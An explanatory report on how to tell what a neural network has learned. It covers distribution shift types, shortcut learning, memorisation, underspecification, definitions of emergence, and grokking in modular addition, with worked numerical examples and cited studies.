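# Distribution Shift and Emergent Generalisation: How to Tell What a Neural Network Has Learned

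## What are distribution shift, shortcuts and emergent generalisation?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, it might turn a chest scan into a diagnosis, or a protein's chemical sequence into its folded shape. Programmers supply examples rather than writing the rule that connects inputs to outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step until the network's outputs closely match the examples. The resulting rule is stored in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the rule is just by reading them.

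A network's failures and successes can each have more than one explanation. A network may fail on new data because the new data differ from the training data (distribution shift), or because its earlier success always depended on an accidental pattern in the training data (a shortcut). When it succeeds, it may have seen nearly the same case before, or it may have learned a rule that holds well beyond the training examples (emergent generalisation). The same network can do several of these things on different cases. The vocabulary comes from statistics, machine learning and philosophy, and some of the terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

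### The training distribution and the held-out test

Let X be the input and Y the correct answer, or label. P(X,Y) is the probability that a particular input and label occur together, and the training distribution is the P(X,Y) that the training examples come from. For a scan classifier, this distribution depends on which patients come to the clinic, which machine scans them, how many of them are sick and how the doctors record their findings.

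In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe how developers usually divide their data. They fit the parameters on a training set and monitor progress on a validation set to catch overfitting, which is a fit to the training examples that does not carry over to new ones. They measure performance on a held-out test set only after training is over. Because the split is normally random, all three sets come from the same source, and statisticians call the test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A test case from the same source as the training data is in-distribution, while one from a source that differs in some stated way is out-of-distribution.

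A held-out score predicts performance in use only if the data met in use come from the same source as the training and test data. Castro and colleagues point out that in medicine they often do not, and that a drop in accuracy can be hard or impossible to measure because new patients arrive without confirmed diagnoses. The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who return to it over many rounds of design let information about it leak into the model, which gradually inflates the score.

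### Types of shift

Any difference between the training distribution and the distribution a model meets later is a distribution shift. To sort the differences, split the joint probability into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) gives how common each kind of input is. P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label once the input is known.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a model trained mostly on older patients moves to a clinic with younger ones. This is the mild case because, as Castro and colleagues note, a predictor that is right in the old setting is also right in the new one, provided that the training data covered the kinds of patient in the new setting.

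In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, two health centres might apply different grading scales, so the same scan gets a different label in each. Learning the old relation better does not help, so someone has to recalibrate the labels or annotate the data again.

Label shift is defined by factoring the joint distribution the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y). The share of each label, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. The standard example is an epidemic, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

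These definitions overlap. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) notes that the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise substantially in an epidemic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 30%, that probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), about 77%. P(Y|X) has changed a lot, though the illness and its diagnosis have not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) separates the categories by requiring P(X) to stay fixed in concept shift while P(Y|X) changes. The distinction matters in practice because developers can correct for label shift by reweighting the old examples to match the new disease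 rate, if they know it.

Another type of shift matters for the worked example below. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y), such as when the same tumour looks different on another scanner or in another population.

All of these names describe data, not models. Whether a shift makes a model fail depends on which features of the input the model relies on.

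### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle differences in wall colour, but were actually smelling the paint. Their performance was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story reached the paper as a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The rats had learned a real cue, which was reliable as long as each colour kept its own smell.

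A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution but fails when an incidental feature of that distribution changes. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from other rules by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Only some rules fit the training examples, and some of those are overfitted and fail an i.i.d. test. Of the rules that pass, shortcuts fail on out-of-distribution data, while the intended rule works there too.

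In a very small demonstration, they trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position to tell the pictures apart, although people had wanted it to use shape.

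Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the people who set the task intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Relying on the lake behind a bird is a shortcut if the task is to classify by the bird's own features, but it is the right approach if the task is to classify by habitat.

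Distribution shift and a shortcut can therefore both explain the same failure, and very often the shift exposes the shortcut. The useful question is whether a model that had learned the intended rule would have failed too.

### A correlation in the data and a correlation in use

A correlation is spurious, in the usual statistical sense, when neither variable influences the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, because the phase of the moon affects both. But the correlation is stable, so someone could still use one to predict the other for a very long time.

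A common cause of this kind is called a confounder. In medical data, the suspected confounder is usually the hospital. If a hospital treats many severe cases and also stamps its scans in its own way, it influences both the label and the image, so the stamp becomes correlated with the disease. Real classifiers have learned such correlations, and a separate section covers the hospital studies. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" more loosely, to mean the stamp itself. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this, and this report uses the causal meaning from here on.

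A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some of these correlations reflect the world, since waterbirds do spend their time on water. Others come from the sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. In either case, an audit of the dataset can reveal the correlation but not whether the model uses it.

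Finding that out means looking at the model's outputs on inputs where the cue does not match the correct answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, starts with this check. It looks at texts that contain a suspect cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, it is probably relying on the cue. This is only a first screen, because the classifier could be responding to another feature that tends to occur with the cue, so the method then tests altered versions of the texts for confirmation.

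### Memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines memorisation precisely. Suppose we train a model many times with a certain example in the training set and many times without it. The example's memorisation score is the chance that the model labels it correctly when trained with it, minus the chance when trained without it. If those chances are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75, and the label would count as memorised under a threshold such as 0.5.

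This definition misses memorisation when the training data contain near-copies. If you remove one of two almost identical scans, the model can still learn from the other, so the score stays close to zero. Below, "memorisation" therefore means, more broadly, success on a case that depends on having seen that case, or a very similar one, in training.

Feldman shows that memorising training examples can help a model generalise. Many natural datasets have a long tail of rare kinds, such as an unusual bird seen from an unusual angle, and some of these appear only once. A model that memorises the label of that single example will do better on the next bird of the same kind. There is no way to tell in advance which single examples represent a rare kind and which are outliers, so a model with close to the best possible accuracy has to memorise both. Feldman proves this for an idealised learner, and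 the result depends on the tail being heavy enough.

Reproducing a training example does not prove memorisation either. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) imagine a training text that contains the value of 2 to the power of 100. A language model that later gives all 31 digits correctly may have stored them or calculated them. They therefore separate the information a model holds about its particular dataset from the information it holds about the process that generated the data, and count only the second as generalisation.

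### Three meanings of "emergent"

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". By this definition, nearly everything a trained network does is emergent, including which features it detects in an image.

Research on language models often uses "emergent" in a narrower sense. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the most common definition, an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Grokking is a similar surprise that comes with longer training, when a network's test accuracy jumps long after it has fitted its training examples.

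Philosophers used the word "emergent" before machine learning researchers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergent things as dependent on their parts yet in some way autonomous from them, as a tornado is from its dust. In C. D. Broad's strict 1925 version, nobody could deduce the properties of the whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations.

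In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that machine learning researchers have used the term "emergence" carelessly. They argue that emergence in complexity science need not be sudden, but requires a new and simpler description that still predicts the system, as fluid dynamics predicts water without following each molecule. They would keep the word for networks that both succeed at a task and form compressed internal representations that account for the success. That standard is fair for asking how a network works inside, but a weaker one is enough for asking whether its rule holds beyond its training examples.

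From here on, "emergent" means only that nobody programmed the rule in. It does not mean that the rule is irreducible. Whether such rules also appear abruptly is an empirical question, which the section on sudden gains in ability examines. Emergent generalisation means learning, without explicit programming, a rule that gives correct answers well beyond the training examples. The star-and-moon network's shortcut was also emergent, because nobody programmed the network to go by position. It was not emergent generalisation, because the rule did not hold far enough beyond the training examples.

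### One classifier, two hospitals

In a hypothetical case, Hospital A trains a network to detect a lung disease from scans. By local routine, technicians there place a small metal marker in the frame for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The network comes to rely on the marker alone, classifying patients as sick if it is present and healthy if it is absent. Hospital B then adopts the network. Technicians there use the same marker for half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones. Each hospital tests the network on 500 sick and 500 healthy people.

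| | Sick, with marker | Healthy, with marker | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 450 sick + 450 healthy = 900 | 90% |
| Hospital B | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 250 sick + 250 healthy = 500 | 50% |

At A the rule is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and at B for 50% of each, so the accuracies would be the same at any disease rate.

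The disease and the way doctors diagnose it are the same in both hospitals, but the probability of a marker given the diagnosis changes, which makes this a conditional shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, would classify it as spurious correlation, which they treat as a separate type of shift where two attributes are correlated in training but independent at test. It also resembles concept shift if we look only at the marker, since the probability that a patient with a marker is sick drops from 90% to 50%.

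Now suppose the scans also show a faint shadow in 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones at both hospitals, and that within each group the shadow and the marker occur independently. A rule based on the shadow would be right 85% of the time at either hospital, but at hospital A the marker rule is more accurate. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients there, a marker multiplies the odds of disease by 9 and a shadow multiplies them by about 5.7, while their absence divides the odds by the same amounts. The marker therefore outweighs the shadow whenever the two disagree, and no rule that combines them can be more accurate at hospital A than the marker alone. Training that rewards only accuracy would not favour the shadow, even though the shadow rule would work equally well at hospital B.

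## Why does a good test score not show which rule a network has learned?

At hospital A the marker rule scored higher than the shadow rule, so a developer who went by the test score would have preferred the wrong one. If the marker and the shadow had instead occurred in exactly the same patients, both rules would have given the same result on every scan from hospital A, and no number of further scans from there could have shown which rule the network had learned. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

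For a trained network, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many different rules fit any finite set of training examples.
2. Some of those rules also agree on nearly every case that the same source will produce later.
3. A held-out test from that source checks the network's answers only on such cases, so rules that agree there get the same score.
4. The score therefore leaves open which of these rules the network has learned.

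Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a small example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using training images whose top-left pixel happens always to be red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network could learn to output x, or it could learn to output "x XOR y", which equals x when y is 0 and the opposite of x when y is 1. The two rules give identical answers on all the training images and on any test images where the pixel is red. If the pixel is yellow, the XOR rule calls every cat a dog. The classic theorems about learning do not rule out this failure, though nobody expects it in a practical system.

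A good test score may not show which of two rules a network has learned, even if the rules sometimes disagree. If they differ on one case in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of containing a case that separates them.

A test score is still good evidence of how accurate the network will be on new cases from the same source. It also doesn't follow that all the rules that fit the data are equally likely. According to the "no-free-lunch" theorems, every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible learning situations, if those situations are given equal weight. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports critics' reply that this weighting describes a uniformly random universe, where learning is impossible anyway. In the actual world, some preferences among rules work much better than others, but a preference must come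 from something other than the data, such as the network's design, the training procedure or the choice of inputs.

### Grue

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a predicate that illustrates the problem. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time T, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before T. An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. Before T, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations predict different colours for every emerald first examined after T. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* concludes that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

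Aaronson and colleagues turn a close variant of the riddle into a learning problem. The inputs are the time t and a feature e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The green rule is f(t, e) = e. The grue rule gives e when t is before T and 1 − e afterwards. If all the data come from before T, a randomly split test set also contains only examples from before T, so both rules score 100%.

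Passing T is therefore a distribution shift. If emeralds stay green, it is a covariate shift, but not a mild one, because the training data include no examples from after T.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as needlessly complicated, because how complicated it is depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before T, green after) would have to define green as "grue before T and bleen afterwards", so "green" would seem contrived to them. Goodman (1984) concluded that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between its sentences.

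Aaronson and colleagues try to make the preference for green precise by counting features. The green rule uses one input feature and the grue rule uses two, so a learner restricted to one-feature rules cannot learn grue. In their theorem, the true rule f and the learned rule h each depend on at most k of n features. Given roughly (d + k log n)/ε training examples, where d measures how flexible the rules are, every such h that fits the training data will very probably have an error of at most ε on the training source. The same bound holds on any new source where the features that f or h uses keep the same joint distribution. Everything else about the inputs may change arbitrarily.

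The theorem does not rule out shortcuts, because the condition covers the features that h uses as well as the ones that matter. The XOR rule depends on the corner pixel, so the guarantee no longer applies once that pixel changes. Knowing whether the guarantee applies therefore still requires finding out which features the network uses.

Goodman's point about language also still holds, because grue becomes the one-feature rule if we replace e with a feature that equals e before T and 1 − e afterwards. Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to data with rotated coordinates, but this recoding is not a rotation. Their result depends heavily on the premise that experience comes already divided into distinguished features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies Goodman's riddle to features that networks detect and people cannot see, which a later section discusses.

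### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal case in which a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong rule. The task is to accept strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, such as 01 or 000111, and reject all others. The training set is every string of zeros and ones up to length 4, of which only 01 and 0011 should be accepted.

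The rule "accept 01 and 0011, and reject everything else" is right on every training string. The training set contains every string up to the length limit, so a held-out test with the same limit cannot show that the rule is wrong. Listing two short strings can also take less space than writing a procedure that checks that the 0s come before the 1s and compares their counts. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data may therefore pick the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer string of the right form.

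Even a test on longer strings could miss this if it reported only overall accuracy. Of the 64 strings of length 6, just one has the right form, so the list gets 63 correct, or 98%. The failure shows up only if the tester measures accuracy separately on the strings the rule should accept.

Within a distribution, though, a preference for short rules has a solid justification. At most 2^k rules have a description of k bits or fewer. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of cases has a probability of at most e^(−εn) of getting n random training examples all right. The chance that any short rule is that bad and still fits the data is thus at most 2^k · e^(−εn). Set that chance to δ and solve for the error:

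ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If a 100-bit rule fits 10,000 examples, its error is at most about 0.74%, with 99% confidence. A short rule that fits this much data is unlikely to have done so by luck.

But the bound applies to every short rule that fits, whether it is the intended rule or a shortcut, and it covers only new cases from the same source. In the string example, broader data would help. A list of all the correct strings up to length 100 needs 50 entries and 2,550 characters, while the general rule stays the same size. Once the list is longer than the general rule, the preference for short rules favours the general rule.

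Yang and colleagues tested this on small networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit. One network received the full written record of the calculation so far. The other, a "recursive" model, received only the subproblem it was currently solving. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. Both networks scored 100% on new expressions with the same coincidence. On expressions without it, the full-record network scored 7.0%, and nearly all its errors came from copying the planted value, which it gave as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive network scored 87.3%. Across six such constructions, the full-record network scored at most 15% on expressions without the coincidence, while the recursive network scored at least 86%.

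The full-record network's wrong answers match a specific wrong rule, which is strong evidence of what it had learned. The evidence that recursion would solve the problem in general is weaker. The recursive model did well because its designers knew which information was irrelevant to each subproblem and hid it. With scans or proteins, people usually don't know in advance which information is irrelevant.

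### Networks with equal scores and different behaviour

Equally accurate rules can differ, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) supplied the classic evidence that real training produces such rules, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. The good rule then performs no better than bad ones on that data, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the network learns. In the original hospital A case, by contrast, the marker was the best cue, so the most accurate networks would all fail at hospital B.

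Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, an invented disease with β = 0.5 per day and D = 4 days and another with β = 0.3 per day and D = 20 days both grow at 0.25 per day, so their early curves look identical. The standard formula for the largest share of people infected at once, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R with R = βD, gives about 15% for the first disease and 53% for the second, and more precise early counts would not help tell them apart.

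D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On the ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

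All 50 copies lost more than about 50 points on the pixelated images. Underspecification explains only why some lost more than others. The loss they had in common needs another explanation, such as a shared weakness.

The language experiments show more directly that the learned rules differed. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed about equally well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated each profession with women or men, and correlated this with the real share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on the gender stereotype much more than others. Ten networks that graded eye disease from retinal photographs differed significantly more in performance on a camera type absent from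 training than on the standard test. Ten networks that classified skin conditions showed a similar result for one skin type, but that result was only exploratory.

These models are old, and scale seems to reduce some of the variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement between seeds is evidence that the result is stable, but little evidence that the networks learned the intended rule. Fifty networks trained at the original hospital A would agree closely because they would all use the marker.

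### Training that avoids some shortcuts

If the data do not determine which rule a network learns, a different training method might help determine it. An ordinary, "discriminative" classifier learns P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns P(X|Y), the probability of the whole input given the label. To classify an image, it calculates how probable the image is under each label and applies Bayes' rule.

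*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares generative and discriminative classifiers on five standard benchmarks. The columns headed "shifted" give accuracy on data from a new hospital for Camelyon, on the worst-scoring group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and on the worst-scoring region at a later time for FMoW. The worst group is typically one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

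| Benchmark and task | Ordinary, same source | Generative, same source | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

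The generative method did better on all five shifted tests, though on CelebA a simple rebalancing of the training data came within half a point of it. On CivilComments the generative method lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy, so a developer who chose by held-out score would have rejected it.

Li and colleagues explain the gain by how the two kinds of classifier are trained. Once an ordinary classifier can label most examples correctly from the background, its error on them is close to zero, so they provide little further signal for adjusting its parameters. It can then memorise the few exceptions instead of learning the shape of the bird. A generative classifier is trained to model the entire image, including the bird, so the signal continues. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation, since the training signal from typical examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier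 but slightly increased in the generative one.

An ordinary text classifier reached 35.7% on the worst group, while a generative classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters reached 61.4%, so size does not explain the difference in this case. Training the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well, without conditioning on the label, did not improve its score, which was 35.4%.

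The method is limited because a generative classifier learns all the features but gives most weight to those that go with the label most consistently. In a simulation where the intended feature was very reliable, it almost ignored the shortcut. With a noisier intended feature, it did worse than the ordinary classifier on both familiar and shifted data. It would not have helped at hospital A either, because the marker would still outweigh the shadow under Bayes' rule.

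### What it could mean to have learned the principle

Accuracy is not enough to show that a network has learned the underlying principle, so that claim needs another standard. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes one that requires neither consciousness nor language. Roughly, a system understands a property of something if it contains an internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, and derives its predictions from that model.

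One part of the standard is compactness. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data, L(H) the length of the hypothesis, and L(D|H) the length of whatever remains to be specified once the hypothesis is known. A hypothesis compresses the data if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

A pure lookup table does not compress its data, because it grows with every new example. Freeborn treats compression as necessary but not sufficient, because a shortcut such as "sick if there is a marker" is also very compact.

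The system's predictions must also stay approximately the same across environments that differ only in things irrelevant to the property, such as the lighting, the background or the hospital. People have to decide which changes are irrelevant, and this depends on the task. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a network that calls everyone healthy is perfectly stable. The predictions must also change correctly when something relevant changes.

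Suppose technicians at hospital A intervened by placing markers on patients at random. Only 50% of the patients with a marker would then be sick, the same as in the whole test group, because a marker doesn't make anyone ill. In the notation of causal inference, P(sick | marker) is 90% in the original data, but P(sick | do(marker)) is 50%. Freeborn calls a model's grasp of such differences causal understanding but doesn't develop the idea. It is the most demanding of these criteria and arguably the closest to what people mean by a principle. A later section describes how researchers test for it.

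All three criteria come in degrees. A rule can be more or less compact, and it can survive a narrow or a wide range of changes. Freeborn illustrates this with two systems trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fits a curve to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduces the observations and fills in positions for the dates between them, but it contains no orbit. The other adjusts the parameters of an elliptical orbit and calculates the positions from that. This gives an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and a period of 687 days. The second system captures much more, though Freeborn grants that building the ellipse into it helped.

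A network can also be at different points on the scale for different inputs, using a general rule for some and memorised cases for others. Freeborn calls this fractured understanding and suspects that it is the usual condition of deep learning systems. Human understanding also has a limited range. A physicist who can catch a ball has learned something real about how balls move, but would probably miss one on the Moon. Newton's laws work on Earth and on the Moon, but fail for a ball moving near the speed of light.

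## Does a sudden gain in ability mean that a network has found the rule?

People usually have to infer a network's rule from its behaviour. But in one case where a network suddenly gained the ability to do a small task, researchers have worked out the rule from the network's parameters. They can therefore compare what the network had learned at each stage of training with how well it scored.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is 37 more than a full turn, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol,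 so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

The network soon got all its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Test accuracy rose to almost 100% after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. This delayed rise is called grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported on similar tasks.

A perfect test score would be unusually informative here because the training and test pairs together include every possible input, leaving no unseen case on which two networks with perfect scores could disagree. But the score wouldn't show how the network calculates the sum, or when in training it learned to.

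### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles:

1. It turns the numbers a and b into the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency: how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
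3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This has its maximum value, 1, at the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. It adds up these scores over five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 can be worked out by hand with one frequency. Neighbouring numbers are then 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The angle-addition identities give (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 for the cosine of the sum and 0.59 for its sine, which correspond to 144°, the position of 2. The possible answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network would answer 2, which is correct.

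With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the runner-up. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands about 3° from the right one and scores 0.998. The other four frequencies put that answer in different places on the circle. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

The best evidence for this account comes from interventions. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose significantly. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main calculating layer with simple formulas of the predicted form, and accuracy did not change. This analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network trained for a single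 task.

The same trigonometry appears in a very different kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to answer sums modulo 23 with pictures of letters, and it grokked too. They always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split between training and test data. With an ordinary random split like Nanda's, a network that had learned only that order doesn't matter could answer about 30% of the test pairs from memory.

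### The circuit forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, so they could look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. Its performance should drop sharply if it relied on the circuit, and barely at all if it had only memorised the pairs.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it depended on them more and more, even for pairs it had already memorised, although its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss suddenly dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network already had the general circuit and was losing its memorised answers.

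So a gradual change inside the network produced a sudden change in its score. But this method could not have forecast the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved earlier in training.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

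Training continued to change the network after it had every training pair right, partly because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Its effect is to add a penalty to what training minimises:

total loss = loss on the training examples + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term still rewards the network for becoming more confident in its right answers, which usually takes larger parameters, but larger parameters also increase the penalty.

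Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this favours the most efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the most confidence for a given parameter size. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store every additional training pair, while the general circuit handles new pairs without changing. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size, much as the general rule for matching zeros and ones became shorter than the list once the list was long enough. If the general circuit also takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and switches later.

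Varma and colleagues tested the idea in reverse by taking a network that had already learned to add perfectly and continuing its training on a small subset of the pairs. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. The network lost the rule even though all the remaining examples were correct. Near the critical size, the theory allows the two circuits to end up evenly matched, and at least 6 of 200 training runs did end with middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%. The researchers predicted both effects in advance, which makes the results better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results.

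One network can also keep both kinds of solution. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, gave random labels to 10% of the training pairs and varied the strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Learned | Learned | 0% right |
| 0.0001 | Almost all learned | Almost all learned | Almost all right |
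| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalises well |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge | Training does not converge | Training does not converge |

With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network applied the rule to new pairs and also stored the exceptions. Slightly stronger weight decay made it lose the exceptions but keep the rule.

### How long the delay lasts

Several theories from 2026 try to explain the length of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the size of the parameters. Let N be the sum of the squared parameters, measured once at memorisation and once after generalisation. Up to a constant factor, the delay in training steps is

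(1/γ) × ln(N at memorisation / N after generalisation)

where γ is the fraction by which weight decay effectively shrinks the parameters at each step. In the simplest training method, γ is the learning rate (the size of each training step) times the weight decay. With their measured γ of 0.00141 and a ratio of 10, the formula gives about 1,600 steps. Halving the weight decay would double that, whereas doubling the ratio would add only about 500 steps. Across 293 runs the delay followed these patterns closely, but a tool for predicting the delay in individual runs was still off by 34.6% on average.

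Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, arrives at a similar timescale but attributes it to weight decay acting slowly in certain directions, rather than to the parameters' total size. A network with more parameters than it needs can change in these directions without altering any of its training outputs, so only weight decay moves it along them. Kim's solution is exact for linear models and approximate for others, although the measured delay in modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

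*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron. The one with the best random start (large and well aligned) grows fastest until it dominates. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but with enough neurons the errors cancel out, as in a majority vote. After memorisation, weight decay removes the remaining noise and then refines the waves.

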